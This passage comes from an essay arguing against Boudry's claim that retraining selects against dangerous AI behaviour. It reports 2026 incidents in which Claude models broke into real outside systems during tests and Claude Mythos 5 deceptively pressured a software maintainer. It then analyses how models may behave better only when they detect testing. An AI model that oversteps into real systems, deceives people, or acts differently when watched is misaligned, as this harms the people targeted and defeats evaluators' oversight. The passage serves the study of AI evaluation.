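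Boudry objects to calling such behaviour deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no intentions, but its genes spread if the patterns work. Boudry argues that a deployed language model is different because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is a good reason to doubt that current models have evolved a desire to survive. But training can still make them more misleading, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and a developer who mistakes a misleading answer for a good one will give it a higher score.

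### The incidents of 2026

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry claims that AI companies invariably respond to apparent deception by retraining their models, so selection works against it. If this applies to dangerous behaviour in general, the breeder view predicts that newer models should behave better than older ones, which recent evidence can test.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions had described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

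A separate incident occurred in July during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October, reports that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet the same model, asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested.

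People trained the models, chose the tasks and started the tests, so these incidents are not evidence of feral evolution. They do show that developers can produce reckless models without meaning to. The fall in attacks and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra both fit Boudry's prediction. But given the newer models' remarks about testing, attacks may have fallen because these models behave better when they think somebody is watching.

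Suppose a model never attacks when it detects a test, and attacks in 20% of all other cases. If it detects half of all tests, it attacks in 10% of tests. If a later version detects 90%, it attacks in 2% of tests, although its behaviour outside tests has not changed. A developer who kept whichever version attacked least in tests would be selecting for the ability to detect tests.

Believing that a situation is artificial could also have the opposite effect. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, the models discounted signs that the systems were real, which may have made an attack seem harmless. The institute's replay suggests this cannot be the whole explanation, because telling Mythos 5 directly that the target was real did not make it attack less. The replay also suggests that asking a model whether an action is harmful is a poor way to predict whether the model will do it. To find out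 whether newer models are really more restrained, testers would need to compare them in situations that the models cannot distinguish from ordinary use.
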